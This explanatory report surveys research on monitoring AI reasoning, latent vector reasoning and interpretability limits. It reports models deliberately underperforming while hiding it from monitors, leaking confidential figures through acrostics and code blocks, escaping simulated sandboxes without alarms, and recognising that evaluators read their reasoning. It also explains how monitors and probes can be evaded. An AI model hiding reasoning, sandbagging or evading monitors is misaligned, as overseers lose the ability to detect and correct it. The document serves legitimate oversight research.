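To find out whether an answer depended on the text, researchers change the text. Take a problem about a man who runs three 60-metre sprints, three times a week. The model writes "3 × 60 = 180, and 3 × 180 = 540" and answers 540 metres. A researcher can run four tests:

- **Removal.** Delete some or all of the reasoning and ask for the answer at once. If the model still answers 540, it can manage without the deleted part.
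- **Alteration.** Change 180 to 190 and let the model continue. If it answers 570, it is using the number in the text.
- **Paraphrase.** Have another model reword the reasoning. If accuracy falls, the original wording may have carried information beyond its ordinary meaning.
- **Filler.** Replace the reasoning with a row of dots. If accuracy holds up, the model was benefiting from the extra computation at those positions, whatever the words were.

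In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much models' answers depend on their written reasoning by shortening or removing it, adding mistakes to it, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with dots. Removing the reasoning changed more than 60 per cent of answers on a set of algebra problems, but fewer than 10 per cent on three sets of easier questions. Paraphrasing made little difference, and models given dots did no better than models given no reasoning. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

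These tests have the same weakness as ablating an attention head. A model that answers correctly without its written reasoning may have used that reasoning in the original run and reached the answer another way in the test. A model can also correct a planted mistake, which makes the text look less important than it was. Even if changing the text reliably changes the answer, the text may omit something else that influenced the answer.

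### Planting a hint

Researchers can test for such omissions by adding an influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues either made option A the correct answer to every example question in the prompt or had the user suggest an answer. The suggested answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Only one of the 426 explanations they reviewed mentioned the influence.

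Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39 per cent. In the loan example, a model that left out the hint would be like one that refuses an applicant because of the postcode but writes only about income.

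An unacknowledged hint is evidence that the reasoning is not faithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers increasingly measure monitorability instead, which is whether someone reading the text can work out what the model did. Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use three kinds of test. A monitor, usually another language model, has to tell whether a planted change affected the answer, which steps the model took on a task with few possible solutions, or whether the result has some property, such as a cheat in a piece of code. The score, called g-mean², is

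share of true cases detected × share of false cases cleared

A monitor scores 0.72 if it detects 80 per cent of cheats and clears 90 per cent of honest runs, and 0 if it flags everything. Guan and colleagues found that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor, and that monitors do better with access to the reasoning than with access to only the model's actions.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three causes of a low monitorability score: the text lacks the necessary information, the text contains it in a form that people and other models can't easily understand, or the text is clear but the monitor misjudges it. A better monitor can fix only the last. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes a check that requires fewer resources, in which an ordinary language model grades how legible the text is and how much of the reasoning it covers.

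### The 2025 case for monitoring, and its warning

Korbak and colleagues, a group of about 40 researchers including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), argued for monitoring chains of thought partly because of how models are trained. If developers reward a model only for its final answers, nothing directly pushes its reasoning to look good, so the reasoning may contain intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Models had already written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before misbehaving. Researchers had also used chains of thought to find faulty tests and to identify models that suspected they were being tested.

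The researchers did not claim that the written reasoning was complete. Written reasoning that looks harmless is weak evidence of safety when a model could have done the harmful part of its reasoning in its activations. Some dangerous acts may also need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks.

They called the opportunity fragile because ordinary development decisions could end it:

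- **More reinforcement learning.** If only results count, the text may drift away from readable English.
- **Grading the reasoning.** A model rewarded for reasoning that looks safe may learn to write safe-looking text without changing what it does.
- **Indirect pressure.** The same weights usually produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people can also change the reasoning.
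- **New architectures.** A model that can do long calculations in vectors may not need to write them down.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well their models' written reasoning can be monitored, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They made no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Users who saw it could report problems, but a company embarrassed by those reports might start training its models to write reasoning that looks respectable.

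OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported in March 2026 that leading models were still poor at following instructions about how to reason. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning when asked to would presumably also struggle to hide something in it.

### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes GPT-6 Astra as substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

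| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (OpenAI, texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed an instruction about its reasoning (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Difficulty of maths problems solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers detected from the reasoning, after an instruction to hide them (OpenAI) | nearly 100% | below 11% |

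The first two measures concern controllability. OpenAI's test pairs exam questions with instructions such as avoiding certain words or alternating capital and small letters. In one example, Astra received a question about an official's nickname and an instruction to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer. Its reasoning was readable but unrelated to how it found the answer.

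The third measure is a time horizon. AISI estimates how long each competition problem would take a strong student, then finds the estimated time at which the model gets half the problems right without writing out any steps. AISI notes that Astra may have encountered some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

OpenAI also ran Guan and colleagues' tests, without asking the models to hide anything and with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra, mainly because Astra wrote less reasoning and sometimes none. Comparing texts of equal length closed much of the gap, but not all of it. In one set of health questions, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers, while Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did, but an auditor who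 read only the reasoning would have missed those mentions.

Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. In one test, Astra scored better because it was worse at concealing a leak, not because it was more open about it. Both models leaked confidential figures, but Astra hid them in conspicuous blocks of code, while Sol used acrostics and image captions.

### What Astra can hide

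In other tests, OpenAI gave the models something to hide. In one, it told Astra to attack a decoy storage system. A monitor with access only to the reasoning detected every successful attack when Astra was not told about the monitor. When the prompt merely mentioned the monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor detected substantially fewer attacks. Some successful attacks contained no reasoning. A monitor that also had access to Astra's actions still detected all of them.

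Actions are less informative when a model does badly on purpose. OpenAI asked both models to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When it also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that checked their reasoning for deliberate underperformance caught nearly all of Sol's cases and fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost no cases from either model, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like a mistake. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour if Astra attempted it.

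OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a task in innocent-looking text. The company gave Astra maths problems that normally took 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve and told it to work on them secretly during a programming job. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor with full access detected this every time. OpenAI therefore suggests that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks it can do without written reasoning.

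*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, disputes that inference. A person plotting a revolution could write train times in a notebook that the secret police read, because train times look innocent. Similarly, a model could write down the parts of a harmful plan that look harmless and leave the incriminating part in its activations. The maths test doesn't rule this out. Its monitor was looking for any irrelevant mathematics, so no part of the forbidden work looked harmless.

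Written reasoning may not be available to outsiders. Users of Astra get summaries of it, and AISI found that up to 80 per cent of these were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. AISI could generally understand the raw text, but it was compressed and contained more unclear phrases than earlier models' reasoning.

### Explanations for the decline

OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra's reasoning directly, and quite confident that architectural changes do not explain the rise in controllability. Controllability rose along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, who was at OpenAI when it released Astra, attributed the decline to a jump in intelligence.

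*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. Given Astra's general ability, the author had expected the time horizon to reach 5 to 9 minutes, not 30. OpenAI had also reported in March that reinforcement learning made reasoning less controllable, but Astra's became more controllable during that stage of training. The paper suggests that training data may now contain many descriptions of companies monitoring chains of thought.

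OpenAI's later experiments support a mixture of causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models that predict text better before further training also reason better without writing. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. These findings are compatible with OpenAI's September statement, which ruled out architecture as an explanation only for controllability.

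Which of these explanations is correct matters in practice, because a company could change its training data or adjust its reinforcement learning but is unlikely to give up better text prediction. Wang and colleagues expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

### AISI's reports of May and December 2026

Taylor had predicted much of this in a May report for AISI. The report examined five sources of evidence about AI systems: behaviour, written reasoning, internal activations, the form in which systems store memories, and honesty training. It concluded that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode unless developers intervened effectively.

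AISI then measured these properties in models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported in December that many were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The results include the following, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report:

- **Work without written reasoning.** Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. No earlier model in the comparison got beyond about 6 minutes. These estimates are somewhat higher than those in the system card.
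- **Control over the reasoning.** Recent models were better at leaving out specified content, but found this hard to keep up over tens of thousands of words.
- **Evading a monitor.** AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models.

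The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent (0.36 × 0.45) of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, so the result measures what the model can do when told to and is a poor guide to how often it would try.

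凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors. In one AISI test, Gemini wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A reader who finds such a sentence can no longer assume that the model would have written the rest of the text the same way in private.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

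### Attempts to preserve readable reasoning

Developers might be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training objective that improved monitorability in models where it had declined and in models where it had not. The paper does not establish whether the gains would last through further training or hold if a model tried to evade monitoring. Training the reasoning text also carries the risk, described by Korbak and colleagues, that a model could learn to produce whatever satisfies the objective.

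Operators can get more evidence without retraining the model. Guan and colleagues improved monitoring by asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. That reasoning comes from a new run, however, and may not describe the original one. They also found that a smaller model that reasons at length can be as capable as a larger one that reasons briefly, and easier to monitor, though it costs more to run.

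*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers what a developer would have to show to base a safety argument on written reasoning. One requirement is that the model can't cause a catastrophe in a single pass, without writing anything. This becomes harder to show as the time horizon increases. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including probes on activations.

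### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A model does not have to turn each intermediate result into a token. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta trained a version of GPT-2 to use what they called continuous thoughts. In ordinary reasoning, the next input is the starting vector of the sampled token. For a continuous thought, it is the model's own final vector:

next input = h(L, t)

A vector of 4,096 numbers at 2 bytes each takes up 65,536 bits, compared with about 17 for a token. The model can therefore pass far more information from one step to the next in a vector, but none of that information appears as text.

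The method had mixed results. On school maths problems, the model scored 34.1 per cent with continuous thoughts, 42.9 per cent with written reasoning and 16.5 per cent with neither. On a logic test that required searching through many connections, it scored 97.0 per cent with continuous thoughts and 77.5 per cent with written reasoning.

The researchers decoded some of these vectors with the output matrix, as the logit lens does. In the sprint problem, the top tokens for the first continuous thought included "180" (3 × 60) and "9" (3 × 3), either of which is a correct first step towards 540. The vector seemed to represent both, whereas a written solution would have to start with one. On the logic test, the vectors also seemed to represent several branches of the search at once. These readings come from a small model on short problems, and a lens can miss anything that has no single-token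 name.

Recurrent depth is a different technique, in which the model runs the same layers repeatedly before it chooses a token. Geiping and colleagues built such a model with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025. It has two opening layers, a block of four that it can repeat, and two closing layers. With 32 repetitions, its effective depth is

2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers

This model still writes tokens, but it can do more sequential work between one token and the next. In the earlier example of a 200-step problem, 132 layers would reduce the minimum number of passes from seven to two. Text would then have to carry information between passes only once, instead of six times.

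Researchers have decoded less from these loops. Geiping and colleagues plotted the successive states and found that some settled at a fixed point, while others, including those for an important number in a maths problem, moved in circles. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) applied two lenses to the same model and found limited evidence that intermediate results appeared in order. The readings depended heavily on the layer and the lens.

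Recurrent depth and continuous thoughts both leave internal states that an investigator can copy. The investigator can replay a model with recurrent depth from its tokens if the log also records the number of repetitions. Continuous thoughts, however, leave no tokens in the log, so the investigator has to recompute the vectors one after another, and a rounding error in one becomes part of the input to the next.

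### Reports about Astra's architecture

On 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people cannot read.

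*Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI acknowledges using a small amount of recurrent depth and believes this has done minimal damage to monitorability so far. Astra still writes chains of thought, and AISI could generally follow them. The evidence does not support the claim that Astra has replaced written reasoning with vectors. It also does not establish how much of the increase in the time horizon came from recurrent depth, since OpenAI's statement about architecture concerned controllability.

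OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). Days later, Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

To check the claim of minimal damage, outsiders need to know how much sequential work Astra can do between readable tokens. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, calls this quantity opaque serial depth and proposes that companies publish independently verified reports of its rough distribution across their models. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier, including prototypes used only internally. Verifiers could interview employees without needing to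 see the designs, and employees would have a way to report false statements to them.

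## What internal states cannot reveal

An auditor who sees only a model's text may be unable to work out what state the model was in. Copying the activations solves that problem, but several explanations may fit the same activations, and nobody has a set of known correct answers about what a model believes.

### Observability and detectability

Control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and other changing systems, has precise terms for how much of a system's hidden state an outsider can infer. According to *Learning Hybrid Dynamics Models With Simulator-Informed Latent States* (2023), a hidden state is observable if someone who knows the system's rules can infer it from measurements over time, whatever state the system started in. Detectability is a weaker condition that allows part of the state to be impossible to infer, as long as that part shrinks to zero by itself and so matters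 less over time.

Take a system whose state x is a pair of numbers. Write x' for the state one step later and y for the measurement:

x' = Ax, y = Cx, with A = diag(0.5, 1.1) and C = (1, 0)

In a system with a two-number state, the first number halves at each step and the second grows by 10 per cent. Only the first number is measured. Neither number affects the other, so the second never influences a measurement, however long an observer waits. The standard test for observability stacks C, the row that maps the state to the measurement, on top of CA, where A is the matrix that updates the state. This gives the rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0). A two-number state is observable only if the two rows are independent. Here the second row is half the first, so the state is not observable.

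| Step | Measurement | Hidden number, growing by 10% | Hidden number, if it shrinks by 10% instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2.6 | 0.35 |
| 50 | almost 0 | 117 | 0.005 |

Suppose an observer guesses that the hidden number starts at 0 when it really starts at 0.01. After 50 steps, the guess is off by 1.17 and getting worse, so the system is neither observable nor detectable. With 0.9 in place of 1.1, the hidden number still can't be inferred from the measurements, but the system is detectable because the error shrinks, reaching about 0.00005 after 50 steps.

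C stands for whatever the auditor measures, which need not be the system's public output. An auditor who keeps one probe score per token measures only one direction and may miss changes in the state along other directions.

### Hidden prompts and white-box access

Liu, Soatto and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024). A standard model can recompute from the text everything it carries from one token to the next. The text therefore determines the activations, so the model is observable to a user who can see all of the text. Even a user who did not see the original prompt can reconstruct the state once the model has written enough to push that prompt out of its context window, the limited stretch of text it can process.

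This same property makes replay possible. As with replay, the observer also needs the weights, which customers of a closed model don't have.

The guarantee doesn't hold when the user can't see the system prompt. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B 100 different hidden prompts, each one token long, and had the models always choose the highest-scoring token. They then grouped the hidden prompts that led to identical answers. Even after 100 tokens, the largest group contained about 35 per cent of the hidden prompts for GPT-2 and 20 per cent for Llama. The activations differed within each group even though the answers were the same. When the researchers optimised the user's message to bring out the differences, the largest group in a test on GPT-2 fell to about 1 per cent of 1,000 hidden prompts. Real system prompts are much longer than one token and usually affect the answer more, so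 we can infer little about commercial chatbots from these percentages.

The researchers also showed how someone could exploit the gap. They computed a hidden vector for Llama 2 7B and asked the model whether large language models are dangerous. With the vector, the answer opened with the same sentence as without it, then directed the reader to a website. Unlike the hidden number in the example above, this hidden state eventually affected the output, but no one could have detected it from the opening sentence.

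Liu and colleagues also prove that a model can be unobservable even without a hidden prompt if it feeds vectors, such as continuous thoughts, back to itself instead of tokens.

White-box access amounts to replacing C = (1, 0) with a matrix that outputs the entire state, so the auditor can read the activations instead of inferring them. To audit a past run, the auditor also needs the hidden prompt.

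### Several explanations for one behaviour

A complete set of activations may still support more than one account of how the model reached its answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to do this, such as:

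- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

A search for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could produce the behaviour alone, found 85 that were always right. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logical steps in about 536 ways that were consistent with the activations. Most of the 45,543 labellings were incompatible with one another.

Méloux and colleagues took two candidate procedures and tested whether swapping activations changed the network's output as each procedure predicted. Both passed perfectly, and between them they could be matched to the network's neurons in 159 ways, so the interventions did not show which explanation was correct. The researchers call such explanations non-identifiable, a statistical term for quantities that the data can't determine.

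When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models might not have this problem of multiple explanations, but think someone would have to show why it disappears.

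Evidence from real language models suggests that different circuits can produce the same behavior. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 fills in the missing name in sentences such as one about John giving Mary a book. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet each produced the right name every time when run alone.

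This result doesn't show that the complete model can use either circuit in place of the other. Removing the first circuit and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, about what guessing would give, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 connections that the circuits share are vital, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

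### Whether the differences matter

Circuits can look different and still do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes 75 circuits extracted from five Pythia models on a task that required copying a token, either common or rare, from earlier in a sequence. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, but the connections that differed also helped with the other kind of token. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished between the two.

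Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, however, found that analyses of GPT-2 on the John and Mary task often lead to different explanations. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect, using only options from published work. A fixed procedure turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the work was spread. Of 15,840 analyses, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73.2 per cent of pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

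Some of this disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored how widely the work was spread, 27 per cent of pairs still disagreed about the layers, compared with 38 per cent for random circuits. The discovered circuits therefore contained some information, though perhaps not enough for two auditors to rely on reaching the same finding. Their behaviour also agreed hardly more often than chance, so they were not interchangeable.

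The two studies are compatible because Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, while Mahale mostly changed the method. But *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can also produce a substantially different circuit.

Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict or control a system. In an audit, whether it needs to be unique depends on what the competing explanations disagree about. If two circuits for the loan model share no connections but both carry the postcode, the finding is the same. If only one does, the auditor can't report either as the reason for the refusal. More targeted interventions may rule one out. Makou and colleagues also suggest repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that most runs select.

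### Three concepts in two dimensions

Individual activations can be ambiguous too. Superposition is the storage of more concepts in a vector than it has dimensions. Suppose a model uses two numbers to represent three concepts, with directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), tax = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. Each direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the other two, and that −0.5 is the interference between them.

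| Concepts present | Activation | Reading for cat | Reading for tax | Reading for rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| cat and tax | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the later layer ignores negative readings, it reads a single concept correctly. When two concepts are present, it reads each at half strness, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The activation is then the same as when no concepts are present, so no method can distinguish these two cases from this activation alone. The rest of the model can't either if it receives only this activation.

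The arrangement works well when concepts rarely coincide. If each concept occurs independently at 1 per cent of tokens, two or more occur together at only about 0.03 per cent. But the individual numbers are hard to interpret. The first number in the activation, for example, rises for cats and falls for both tax and rain. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things in this way. Superposition has been their main explanation for such neurons and their main reason for training sparse autoencoders. Chen and colleagues argue mathematically that superposition also makes a task likely to have several circuits with little overlap.

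### The dispute over clean neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimates that, in Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks that many apparently unrelated jobs are extensions of an earlier one. For example, during training one neuron went from detecting "iy" to detecting "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

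The essay presents its account as a working hypothesis. Its percentages depend on how many weak activations the analyst counts and where the analyst draws the boundaries between concepts.

Goodfire followed it with measurements on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in these experts, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given these descriptions, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the test was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

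Anthropic's research supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what those neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B seems polysemantic because it activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. Earlier, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that researchers can describe a model's computations as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

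Given these results, auditors may be able to study a model's own neurons without first training an approximation of them, but the results don't mean that a small number of neurons will explain an answer. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in error to 23 open models. To stay within that limit, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5 per cent. Because the largest has many more neurons, the number needed still rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

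Clean neurons wouldn't eliminate interference in the residual stream either. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, each of which adds its own fixed direction to a vector of 4,096 numbers. At most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so many must overlap even if every neuron has exactly one function. The overlap is usually far smaller than the 0.5 in the example with three concepts, because two random directions in a space this large typically have a product of about 0.016. But the combined effect of many such overlaps still interferes with a probe or lens that reads the residual stream.

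Readable neurons also don't guarantee a unique explanation. Goodfire gave Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King*, and it answered "Scar". With 18 neurons removed, it answered "Simba", an intermediate step in solving the riddle. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) built similar groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, but did not test the original 18. Changing a whole group made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 riddles. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. On 17 of the 28 riddles, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the preference. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff between sure and unsure after seeing some of the results.

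Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how a causal test can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a small Qwen model reduced its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the neurons had nearly the same values for every question. The model depended on them to answer, but they apparently held no information about any particular city. An auditor who ran only the first test might wrongly conclude that they stored facts about capitals.

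Despite these difficulties, neurons can be useful in practice. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that had been given additional training. They were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text.

### No ground truth for beliefs

Researchers could check their readings of Othello-GPT because the moves determine the board. They have no comparable way to check readings of a model's beliefs. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether a model believes a statement, using examples labeled true or false. The probe then indicates that the model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. The probe may be wrong, or the model may actually hold this false belief. The labels can't settle this, because they record whether a statement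 is true, not whether the model believes it.

Labels taken from the model's own answers are wrong whenever the model says something it does not believe, which is what an auditor hopes to detect. Researchers can also train a false belief into a model so that they know what to look for, but that belief may have a different internal form from one that arose in ordinary training.

There may not always be a single fact about what a model believes. In the language-swapping experiment described earlier, the model labeled a Spanish passage French but continued it in Spanish. Whether it "believed" the passage was French depends on whether belief means the label it gives or what guides its writing.

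Researchers rarely know for certain what a network has learned, but one with random weights has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar test in which a probe on the activations of a BERT model with random weights predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The activations still preserved some information about the words, even though the network had no concept of a good review.

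The paper recommends comparing every finding with the result of the same method on a randomised network. This would expose a probe that relies only on the wording, but passing the test doesn't show that a probe has detected a belief. A natural language autoencoder's statement that "the model believes the user is lying" is even harder to assess, because the autoencoder may also have made it up. Auditors can avoid much of the problem by making narrower claims that another auditor can test, such as "this direction predicts which answer the model will give, and reversing it reverses the answer".

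### How little a clean result proves

When an inspection finds no sign of a behaviour, the behaviour may be absent or the method may have missed it. Theoretical work in cryptography has shown that, under standard assumptions, a developer can plant some behaviours in certain kinds of model so that no feasible inspection would find them, even with full access to the weights.

For less extreme cases, an auditor can calculate how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction r of runs, and a detector catches a fraction s of those cases and raises no false alarms. The chance of no alarms in n independent runs is

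(1 − rs)ⁿ

If the behaviour an auditor is looking for occurs in 1 per cent of runs, the chance that a perfect detector finds no cases in 300 runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An auditor who finds nothing can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. If the detector misses half of all cases, the same result rules out only rates above about 2 per cent.

The result should also change the auditor's opinion by different amounts. Suppose the auditor starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that the model has a bad behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of runs:

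| Share of cases the detector catches | Upper limit on the rate after 300 clean runs | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 5.3% |
| 11% | 9.0% | 15% |
| 0% | none | 20% |

The third row is realistic for some behaviours, such as the deliberate wrong answers that OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to hide. The situation in the last row can also occur. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though this required access to the probe or control over the model's training.

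The auditor rarely knows s, the fraction of cases the detector catches. Researchers estimate it by planting examples and counting how many the detector catches, but planted examples may be easier to catch than the ones nobody thought of. If the estimate of s is too high, the calculated upper limit on the rate will be too low.

The calculation also holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If 300 runs consist of 30 slight variations on each of 10 scenarios, they may provide little more evidence than 10 runs would. Even with a perfect detector, 10 independent runs would rule out only rates above about 26 per cent. If the model can recognise a test, the result may not apply outside the test, as the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed.

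Rare behaviours take far more runs to rule out. A rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 incidents in a million runs. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 clean runs with a perfect detector, or about 600,000 with one that misses half the incidents.

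## Auditing outputs with state records, and what the law requires

Audits often begin with an output that nobody can explain. Anthropic's researchers found several such outputs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in early 2026. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report how these outputs were investigated with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words.

### From a Russian reply to a fault in the training data

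Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language when the prompt was entirely in English. One of these prompts mentioned vodka, which looked like the obvious reason for a Russian reply. The researchers tested that idea and arrived at a different one:

1. They ran the NLA on the transcript. Its explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared, and suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker writing in a second language.
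2. They changed "vodka" to "champagne". The model still answered in Russian.
3. They counted the names of languages in the explanations for five transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The language of the reply came up long before the model began to write in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.
4. The model seemed fixated on the user's "real" language with very little to go on, so they suspected faulty training examples. If someone had translated a prompt into English but left the reply in the original language, a model trained on the pair would learn to look for hints of that language.
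5. They later found training data that matched this description.

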